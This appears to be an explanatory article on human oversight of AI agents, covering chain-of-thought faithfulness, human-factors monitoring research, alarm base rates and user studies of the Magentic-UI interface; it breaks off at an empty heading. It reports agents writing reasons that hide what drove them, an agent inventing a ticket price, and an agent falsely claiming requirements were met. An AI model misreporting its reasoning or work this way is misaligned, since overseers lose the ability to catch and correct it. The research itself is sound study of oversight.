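# Human oversight of autonomous agents through learned descriptions of what they believe

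## What does a supervisor see, and what is a learned description?

Human oversight of autonomous agents means watching machines that act on their own and stepping in when they go wrong. The machine may be a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or an office program that runs on a large language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text). Its supervisor is the person who watches it and can approve, stop, redirect or correct it. Much of what supervisors see is text about the machine, such as a running commentary, a plan, or a one-line reason beside an "approve" button, and they rarely look at the machinery itself. A learned description is text that a trained model writes about an agent's beliefs, reasons or plans, and it can be wrong.

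### Agents and the people who watch them

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that complete tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own steps and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from an older and broader textbook definition, that an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. This includes robots and cars as well as programs. A software agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like fetch a web page or cancel a subscription.

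Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a simple program that does sums in the background all day has a lot.

A supervisor can approve an agent's action before it happens, interrupt one under way, correct the agent (its plan, information or instructions), and review afterwards what it did. Agents differ in how much of this they allow. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a user acting as a "collaborator" can edit the agent's plan directly and take over at any moment. A "consultant" can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

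A supervisor has to notice a problem before she can use any of these powers well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist watches an AI tool's outputs for errors, judges that one endangers a patient, decides to override it and changes the report. The supervisor of a language-model agent is often also its user, who wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the reasons oversight is hard.

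People commonly distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop", often loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test, which is whether the process would still yield a decision without the human. If it wouldn't, she is in the loop and acts as a gate. If it would, and she could only change or stop the result, she is on the loop and acts as a switch. One person can be both. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) but can only override the route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for her to do either, so she can only set its thresholds in advance.

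An approval prompt is therefore a gate, and a stop button is a switch. Reviewing last week's log also counts as being on the loop, but it can only change decisions made after the review. A gate guarantees little by itself. Baum and Laux point out that someone who approves everything without judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends that deployers mix approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review to suit the risk and reversibility of each action. A supervisor who inspects fewer actions individually depends more on summaries of the rest.

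### Records, explicit beliefs and learned descriptions

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the supervisor of a language-model agent sees its written reasoning, the tools it selects, the arguments it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules and the content it produces. These can look much alike on a screen but differ a great deal as evidence, so it helps to know where each one came from.

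A record is a log of what happened, produced by something other than the agent. When an agent calls a tool, the surrounding software logs the call and the result. Screenshots and sensor readings are also records. Records can be misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault whose security AI might tamper with the camera so that the picture shows a diamond that is no longer there. But a record does not depend on how well a model puts the agent's state into words.

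A belief, in the functional sense that matters here, is whatever an agent takes to be true when it chooses an action; the word implies nothing about experience. Some agents hold beliefs in a form that their designers fixed beforehand. A delivery robot might store a probability for each place it could be, 0.7 for the loading bay and 0.3 for the corridor, and its planner would use those numbers to pick a route. Older "deliberative" agents, which Lassiter and Bent describe, keep a symbolic picture of their surroundings and reason over it more or less logically, so that a programmer can print the list of statements. An interface can copy such beliefs straight to the screen. (The same survey describes purely "reactive" agents, which run on condition-action rules with no internal picture of the world, and which therefore have no belief of this kind to print.)

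An explicit belief may still need translating. The vault's prediction model might store what is present at every point in space, while the vault's owner only wants to know whether the diamond is inside. A person can write this translation by hand, as a search for the diamond among the points inside the vault.

Nobody can do that for a language model at present, at least not in general. Its internal state consists of activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer, and no designer assigned them meanings. So the supervisor gets learned descriptions instead. The most common is the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that a chain of thought "remains a learned representation" even though it can look like a complete account of the computation, and that its contents depend on the pressures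 of training. Summaries and stated beliefs are also learned descriptions.

Another kind of learned description is the output of an activation verbaliser, a language model that developers have trained to put another model's activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a version in which one network turns an activation into a few short phrases, a second network turns the phrases back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately.

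Christiano and colleagues give the general form of the worry in a thought experiment. Developers attach a "reporter" to the vault's prediction model and train it to answer questions about what is going on. They can only train it on scenes where people are confident of the right answer. Two different reporters would score perfectly on those scenes. One translates the predictor's state into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that answer. If the diamond is gone but a tampered camera still shows it, the first reporter answers that it is gone and the second answers that it is there. Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately simple predictor and do not claim to know which reporter training would produce, but they argue that good answers on the checkable scenes do not settle the question.

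### Upstream and side descriptions

A description's position relative to the choice of action matters as much as its content. An upstream description is one the agent reads before it chooses, so changing the text can change the action. A chain of thought is upstream, as is a plan that the agent consults step by step. A side description is produced alongside or after the choice. Examples are a status line that a second model writes for the display, a justification that the agent writes after acting, and a verbaliser's output. Editing a side description changes what the supervisor reads but not what the agent does.

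*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) draws a related distinction between chain of thought as computation, where the model relies on the text to reach its answer, and chain of thought as rationalisation, where the model had already settled the answer and the text plays no causal part. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A chain of thought is upstream by position, since the model reads it before answering, but it may still be a rationalisation.

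A model can rely on its text as a whole without every influence on its answer passing through that text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that diagnoses a patient. The model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then let the patient's age tip the answer in a single pass through the network, without writing anything about age. In the paper's experiments, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and the text almost never mentioned it. A description can therefore be incomplete even when it is upstream of the answer and correcting it has a chance of working.

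### From the world to the correction

Take an invented case. A company asks an office agent to cancel software licences that nobody uses. The agent is about to cancel licence A, and beside the "approve" button its display shows one sentence: "no logins in 90 days". Several steps connect the facts about licence A to whatever the supervisor does next:

world → agent's internal state → description → supervisor's judgement → correction

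The agent takes in some of the facts about who uses licence A, from a login log or a staff directory, and ends up in a state that leads it to cancel the licence. A model turns that state into a sentence, or writes a likely sentence without drawing on the state. The supervisor reads the sentence, forms a view of both the licence and the agent, and approves the cancellation or corrects the agent. Her correction has to change whatever led the agent to pick A, or the agent will make the same mistake again.

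Two separate mismatches can arise before the supervisor reads the description. A belief gap occurs when the agent is wrong about the world, such as when it believes nobody uses A but people do. A description gap occurs when the description is wrong about the agent, such as when it says missing logins led the agent to A but something else did.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make a similar pair of comparisons to test language models for honesty. They compare what a model believes with the ground truth to measure its accuracy, and what it states with what it believes to measure its honesty, so a model can be honest about a mistaken belief or dishonest about a correct one. To get the statement, they put the model in a situation that rewards saying something false. To find the belief, they ask about the same fact neutrally several times and check that the answers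 agree.

The match with oversight is imperfect in two ways. First, a description gap can occur without any intention, whereas lying requires an intention to mislead. Second, the benchmark's B is something the model writes when it isn't under pressure, which may not be the state that produces a tool call.

A supervisor can rarely make either comparison, because she has no direct view of the agent's state. She can only compare the displayed sentence with a record of what happened. Suppose the question is whether anybody logged in, yes or no. If the sentence disagrees with a reliable log, either the sentence misreports the agent's belief or the belief is false, but not both, and she cannot tell from the log which. If they agree, either the belief is true and correctly reported, or it is false and misreported, so that the two errors cancel out. The agent may also have acted on a belief that had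 nothing to do with logins.

### Four cases for licence A

In each cell below, the display shows the same words, "no logins in 90 days". "Right" and "wrong" refer to the belief the agent acted on.

| | Faithful description | Unfaithful description |
|---|---|---|
| Right belief | The agent went by the login log, and the log is complete. Nobody has used A since spring. The supervisor checks, approves, and is right to. | The agent went by the staff directory, which lists everyone assigned to A as having left the company. They have, but only last month, and they logged in until then. The supervisor finds recent logins and blocks a sound cancellation. |
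| Wrong belief | The agent went by a login log that omits one sign-in route. People use A daily. The supervisor checks the full log, blocks the cancellation and points the agent to the full log. | The agent went by the staff directory, which is out of date: the people it lists as gone have changed department and use A daily. The supervisor finds the logins and blocks the cancellation, but tells the agent to reread the login log. The directory error stays. |

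A display is most useful when the agent's belief is wrong and the description is faithful. The description then contains the agent's own mistake, so a supervisor who checks it finds the fault and corrects the right thing. If the belief is wrong and the description is unfaithful, the supervisor still saves licence A, because the description happens to be checkable and false. But she has corrected an error the agent did not make, so the next licence with a stale directory entry is at the same risk.

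In a variant of that last case, the people assigned to A have changed department, as before, but they also stopped using A in the spring. The sentence on the display is true. The supervisor confirms it against the full log and approves the cancellation, which does no harm. Yet the agent cancelled A because it falsely believed those people had left the company. The directory also lists the users of licence B as gone, though they work in it every day. Having just confirmed the agent's stated reason for cancelling A, the supervisor has some excuse for checking less carefully when it comes to B.

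The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour it and which guide her in acting. "No logins in 90 days" is a good normative reason for cancelling A, but it wasn't the motivating one. In the faithful case with the incomplete log, the agent had a motivating reason that was not a normative one. *Reasons for Action* gives a similar example in Galahad, whose pointless activity we can explain by citing the false beliefs he acted on, though they do nothing to justify it.

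### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Faithfulness is how well a description matches what drove the agent. "No logins in 90 days" is faithful if an apparent lack of logins led the agent to cancel A, even where the log was incomplete. Accuracy is a match with the world, and a belief or a sentence can have it; the displayed sentence is accurate if nobody logged in, whatever the agent went by. Plausibility is how convincing the description sounds to a reader. It is the same in every cell of the table, because the words are the same. "Directory status field equals 4" might be entirely faithful and persuade nobody. (Some authors use "faithfulness" for a match between a model's output and the user's input, a usage that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as a source of confusion.)

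In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart. They say a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce plausible explanations that are not guaranteed to be faithful. They worry that a judge could mistake such an explanation of a model's reoffending forecast for the model's reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a similar habit among experienced software developers, who treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

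A description can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the agent reached its own. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its verdict. It highlights random content words when the verdict is right and random punctuation when the verdict is wrong. Users learn to trust verdicts that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its verdict. How much faithfulness a supervisor needs can depend on the decision. An accurate sentence may be enough for a single approval of licence A, but to predict what the agent will do with licence B, she needs to know what it based its decision on.

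Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any description of a complicated model will be completely faithful, since a description simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful it is for particular tasks and inputs. They reject having people rate the descriptions for faithfulness, because a reader who does not already understand the model can only rate how plausible they sound. For licence A, a better test would be to correct the directory entry, leave the login log unchanged, and see whether the agent still tries to cancel it.

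## What makes a monitoring signal useful to a person?

A faithful description can still be useless to a supervisor if it comes too late or appears among fifty others that require no action. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were studying what pilots and plant operators need from a display decades before there were language models to supervise. Their work suggests, roughly, that a signal is useful if it helps the supervisor make better decisions and she can spare the attention it takes. This is hard to achieve, largely because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

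### The work that automation leaves over

Engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that they still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In process plants and on flight decks, those tasks are usually checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't. She called it ironic that more may depend on the operator as the system becomes more advanced.

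Taking over from automation is hard for someone out of practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching automatic controls may operate the plant like a beginner just when something has gone wrong. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must step in at once has no time for this.

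Watching is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an alert operator cannot check in real time that a computer is weighing factors correctly if it is there because it weighs more of them, faster, than a person can. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

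"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, a person who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins. Language-model agents do not meet this condition. A learned description gives the supervisor steps she can follow, but they may not be the steps the agent took.

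*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic system while doing other tasks. In the study, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When the computer missed a fault, as it sometimes did, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

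Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 for half of the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the gauge task by hand. Once the computer took over, the group with the changeable computer soon caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the group with the steady computer caught far fewer. The gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the steady computer improved but never caught up.

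Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven, so the rarity of misses does not explain the result, at least within that range. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the idea that people settle early on a fixed view of a device that behaves consistently, and then stop questioning it. All the volunteers knew that the automation was not completely reliable, but evidently this was not enough to keep them checking. The study was small, and its "high" reliability of 87.5% is far below what anyone would accept in a cockpit, but the researchers suspected that the same complacency could limit performance at 99% or more.

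### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

These volunteers lacked what human factors researchers call situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) describes three levels of it, each building on the one before: perceiving the relevant things in a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen to them next. With the office agent from the previous section, the supervisor might perceive that the agent is about to cancel licence A, understand that this licence covers the program the finance team uses to close the books each quarter, and project that the team will be locked out on the last day of September. A supervisor who only perceives the cancellation has no reason to object to it. Attention and working memory limit how many of these levels a person reaches, and reading a long commentary on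 an agent's activity uses up both.

The "out-of-the-loop" problem is the trouble people have taking over from automation after relying on it for a while. In this sense of the term, unlike Baum and Laux's, a supervisor who approves every action can still be out of the loop if she has stopped following what the agent is doing.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who receive decisions do not work through the situation the way people who make them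 do. If that is right, a better display can repair only part of the loss, since reading an account of a decision is still more passive than making one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines a different remedy, dividing a task between person and computer at an intermediate level of automation so that the person keeps doing some of the thinking.

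### What should the agent display?

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, turned Endsley's three levels into a specification for displays. It defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The entries for licence A below are invented.

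| Level | The supervisor's question | What the display provides | Licence A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the agent trying to do? | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Cancelling A, to cut software costs" |
| 2 | Why? | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | "No logins in 90 days; A is not on the protected list" |
| 3 | What will happen? | Predicted results, the chance of success, and uncertainty | "Saves £4,000 a year; 5% chance that somebody still needs it" |

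Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels do not have to build on one another. An operator in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without reading the reasons. The levels also differ in how a supervisor could check them. She can compare a proposed action with the log of what the agent did, and over many cases she can see whether trouble occurs about one time in twenty when the agent predicts a 5% chance of it. But she cannot tell from a log whether the stated reason was the agent's actual reason.

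Chen and colleagues want people's trust in an agent to match its reliability, so they do not expect transparency simply to raise trust. A display that reveals an unreliable agent ought to lower it. They measure success by what the operator does with each suggestion. Accepting a good suggestion is proper use, and overriding one is "disuse", which tends to follow from too many false alarms. Accepting a bad suggestion is "misuse", or overreliance. They also distinguish operators who correct a bad suggestion from those who notice that something is wrong but make the wrong correction. The supervisor did the latter by sending the office agent back to the login log when the staff directory was at fault.

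Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to rise with the amount of information on a display, unless the display also takes over some of her mental work, for example by calculating the chances of success. This is a risk for the whole approach, because an explanation panel could overload the person it should help. That would be an irony in Bainbridge's sense, which covers any solution that makes its problem worse. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply the idea to their own field's standard remedies, including better design.

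### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a fallback. Every participant worked at three levels of transparency, with eight missions at each. In three of the eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, so a participant who always took its advice would have failed those three. Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose with the level of transparency. Workload and response times did not increase, whereas earlier studies had found that transparency helped only when it also added work and slowed responses.

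Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) got a more complicated result in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Sixty people each supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. An agent, RoboLeader, suggested a detour 18 times over three missions, and 6 of the suggestions were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one based on map icons and text messages from command that confirmed a threat or reported that it had cleared. Meanwhile, they watched camera feeds for hostile figures and answered command's questions. The experimenters divided them into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion, one also saw RoboLeader's reason for it, and one saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six.

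| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust in the agent (scale 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who were given no reasons for the agent's suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones, while people who were given reasons accepted about a fifth. The groups did not differ significantly in how many good suggestions they rejected, so the improvement did not come from rejecting everything. Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit, even though a supervisor should want to know that a report is six hours old. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. An old report may still be true, and participants who were unsure how to interpret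 its age seem to have defaulted to following the agent's suggestion.

Asking people how much they trust or like a display is a poor way to judge whether it helps them make good decisions. In Wright's experiment, the group that caught the most errors trusted RoboLeader least, significantly less than the group that also saw the age of the information, and gave it the lowest usability ratings. In Mercado's experiment, trust and performance rose together, although the agent was wrong about as often as RoboLeader (three times in eight, against one in three). Mercado's participants tried all three displays and could compare them, while each of Wright's saw only one, which might explain the different results. Two related studies of displays that show uncertainty also suggest that trust and usability ratings are poor measures of performance. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance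 improved while usability ratings seemed to fall, and *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

Wright and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between their groups, in either questionnaires or eye-tracking, but the eye-tracking covered only 12 people per group and could easily have missed a modest increase. The firm result is the drop in wrong suggestions accepted, since the overall gain in correct decisions just missed the usual threshold for significance. In a second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the original route, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. A reason may therefore help most when the person has little other information.

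RoboLeader's suggestions and messages came from a script. Participants had to judge whether its stated reasons still held, but they didn't have to question whether those were its actual reasons. The experiment therefore shows how a description can help a person when there is no description gap.

### Tests for a useful signal

A signal has to separate good actions from bad ones. The green light in the flight simulation failed to do this because it stayed on whether the computer was doing its job or had just missed a fault. A written explanation can fail in the same way. If an office agent is as likely to write "no logins in 90 days" about a licence in daily use as about an abandoned one, the supervisor can't use the sentence to tell which kind she is looking at, however relevant it sounds. A signal's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears with bad actions than with good ones.

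A signal also has to arrive while the action can still be stopped or undone. Bainbridge sorts failures by how much time they leave the operator to respond. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. She says that if such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. She also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so a signal about the trend is more useful than one about the final breakdown. Timing was easier for Wright's participants because the simulation paused while they decided. An agent sending an email doesn't pause like this unless someone has built that in. For licence A, a slow signal can still be useful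 if the cancellation takes effect after 30 days, but not if the users' files are deleted immediately.

The signal must point to something the supervisor can do. If it reads "Unusual activity, score 0.83", she can stop the agent or let it run, but she can't tell what needs fixing. She can act on "Cancelling A because the directory lists its users as gone" by looking up the relevant directory entry and correcting it if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues include "directability" among the features of a transparent system, meaning that operators can change the system's assumptions and steer its problem-solving. Without some such control, a detailed account of an agent's reasons may improve her understanding, but she can still only stop the agent or let it run.

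Finally, the signal should save more attention than it takes. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer aid than without one, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Using the signal should be compared with what the supervisor would otherwise do with the time, such as inspecting the action directly or inspecting other actions that nobody has looked at.

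### How many alarms are real?

An example with invented numbers shows how these tests interact. An agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, and 10 of them are harmful. An alarm fires on 90% of the harmful actions and on 5% of the other 990.

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
- Expected alarms in total: 58.5
- Share that are real: 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15%

The alarm is good by the first test because it is 18 times as likely to fire on a harmful action as on a harmless one. Yet more than five in every six alarms are false, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and an alarm only narrows those odds to 99 to 18. For the same alarm, the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the rate of harm before any alarm has fired.

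| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Expected alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 10 | 58.5 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 | 50.9 | 0.9 | 2% |

As an agent becomes safer, an alarm about it is less likely to be real, even if the alarm system stays the same. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the supervisor works through about 56 alarms for each real one, and a person who has dismissed dozens in a row has good reason to expect the next to be false too.

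Suppose each review takes two minutes and the reviewer recognises 60% of the harmful actions she reviews. In the original case of ten harmful actions, the 58.5 reviews take 117 minutes. She stops 0.60 × 9 = 5.4 harmful actions and 4.6 go through. The alarm missed one of these, and she reviewed the other 3.6 but let them pass. She spends about 22 minutes reviewing for each harmful action she stops.

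Without the alarm, she would have to review all 1,000 actions, which takes over 33 hours. If she still caught 60% of the harmful ones, she would stop 6, barely more than with the alarm, and she is unlikely to sustain that rate for 33 hours. The alarm therefore passes the attention test easily, even though most of its alarms are false. But if she wrongly blocks one in ten of the harmless actions it flags, she also stops about 5 good actions a week, nearly as many as the harmful ones she stops.

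An alarm that caught all ten harmful actions, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise the number she stops only from 5.4 to 6. Halving the false alarms would save her about 50 minutes but stop no more harmful actions, unless fewer false alarms made her more attentive. If her recognition rate rose from 60% to 80%, she would stop 7.2. A description of the agent's reasons might help raise that rate by giving her something to check.

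The description also takes time to read and check. If this adds a minute to each review, she spends nearly an extra hour a week to stop 1.8 more harmful actions, which is probably worthwhile if the actions are serious. But the 80% recognition rate is an assumption about how the description affects her judgement. If it makes harmful actions sound reasonable, whether or not it is faithful, the rate might fall to 40%. She would then spend the extra hour and stop only 3.6 harmful actions, compared with 5.4 without the description.

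## Do current agent interfaces help people catch errors?

The 60% recognition rate in that example was an assumption. In 2026, researchers measured such rates for people supervising language-model agents. Participants typically caught about half of the errors in front of them, sometimes fewer, and were often confident in work they had wrongly accepted.

### Supervising Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user types a task and the agent proposes a plan, which she can edit before work starts. She can watch the agent's browser live and take it over at any point, and the agent must ask her before it does anything irreversible. A column of text, the trace, lists the plan's steps, describes each action and summarises each group of actions. She can open screenshots beside the text from within it,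 so the trace mixes learned descriptions with records.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this interface with 12 participants each. In the first, participants supervised an agent on three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, listing a cooking site's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family of four visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Participant and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

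The most common problem with the aquarium calculation was that the agent couldn't find the youth price. In six attempts it estimated the price instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because she happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

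In the one pizza order that failed, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. She could have checked the browser but relied on the log.

Other participants had doubts but dismissed them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This works for an absurd answer, but a total based on an invented ticket price looks as plausible as a correct one. Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, which made it hard to read in full. Some also had loose standards for success, so not every remaining error had gone unnoticed. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes but thought that five was probably enough.

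### Three ways to summarise a finished run

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and asked participants to judge whether finished answers were correct. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study. The full trace stayed available. The first display was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short text justifying the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a specification that listed requirements and assumptions. Requirements were things that had to be true for the answer to be right, for example that the agent had searched for Friday trains when the user wanted to travel on a Friday. A tick marked each requirement the agent had met. Assumptions were choices the agent had made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

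| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The recognition rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to recognize. Participants spent about a third longer with the specification and turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The extra reading may have helped as much as the lists did.

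When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One thought she "could follow a similar process". But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and copy the wrong number. A flowchart that shows the visit and the page gives a person little help in checking the number. Seeing the process does help when the agent skips a step. In one task, the agent had to check whether a review's author had a child, and a participant caught the error because the agent never did so.

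The presence of evidence also reassured people. Some accepted wrong answers because they saw supporting material for every criterion they could think of, and some did not open all the screenshots. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed actions tends to leave out.

### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

The third study compared the original trace with a new interface built around the specification. In the new interface, clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the matching passage and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

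| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences. For the time taken to recognise a wrong answer, the calculation runs as follows:

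- Difference between the averages: 229.6 − 270.8 = −41.2 seconds
- Standard deviation, combining both conditions: about 61.7 seconds
- Difference in standard deviations: −41.2 ÷ 61.7 = −0.67
- After the small-sample correction (× 0.97): −0.65

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whatever the sign. Estimates from 12 people are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly −1.5 to 0.1 for time, from −0.5 to 0.9 for accuracy, and from about zero to 1.9 for confidence. The new interface may have saved no time, and the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy.

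Still, the small gain it found is less encouraging than it looks, because it apparently didn't come from catching more errors. The published averages suggest that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The rise from 73% to 77% came from participants accepting two right answers that people had rejected with the original trace. With the new interface, those who missed an error were also more confident that they hadn't.

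Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the new displays by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. Participants might have questioned such a claim in the trace, but the new displays showed it as a finished item on a checklist. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

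The three studies had 28 different participants in total, all employees of a large technology firm. In the last study, participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. A working product would also need a model to write the requirements and assumptions, and that model could add mistakes.

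### Bugs that pass the tests

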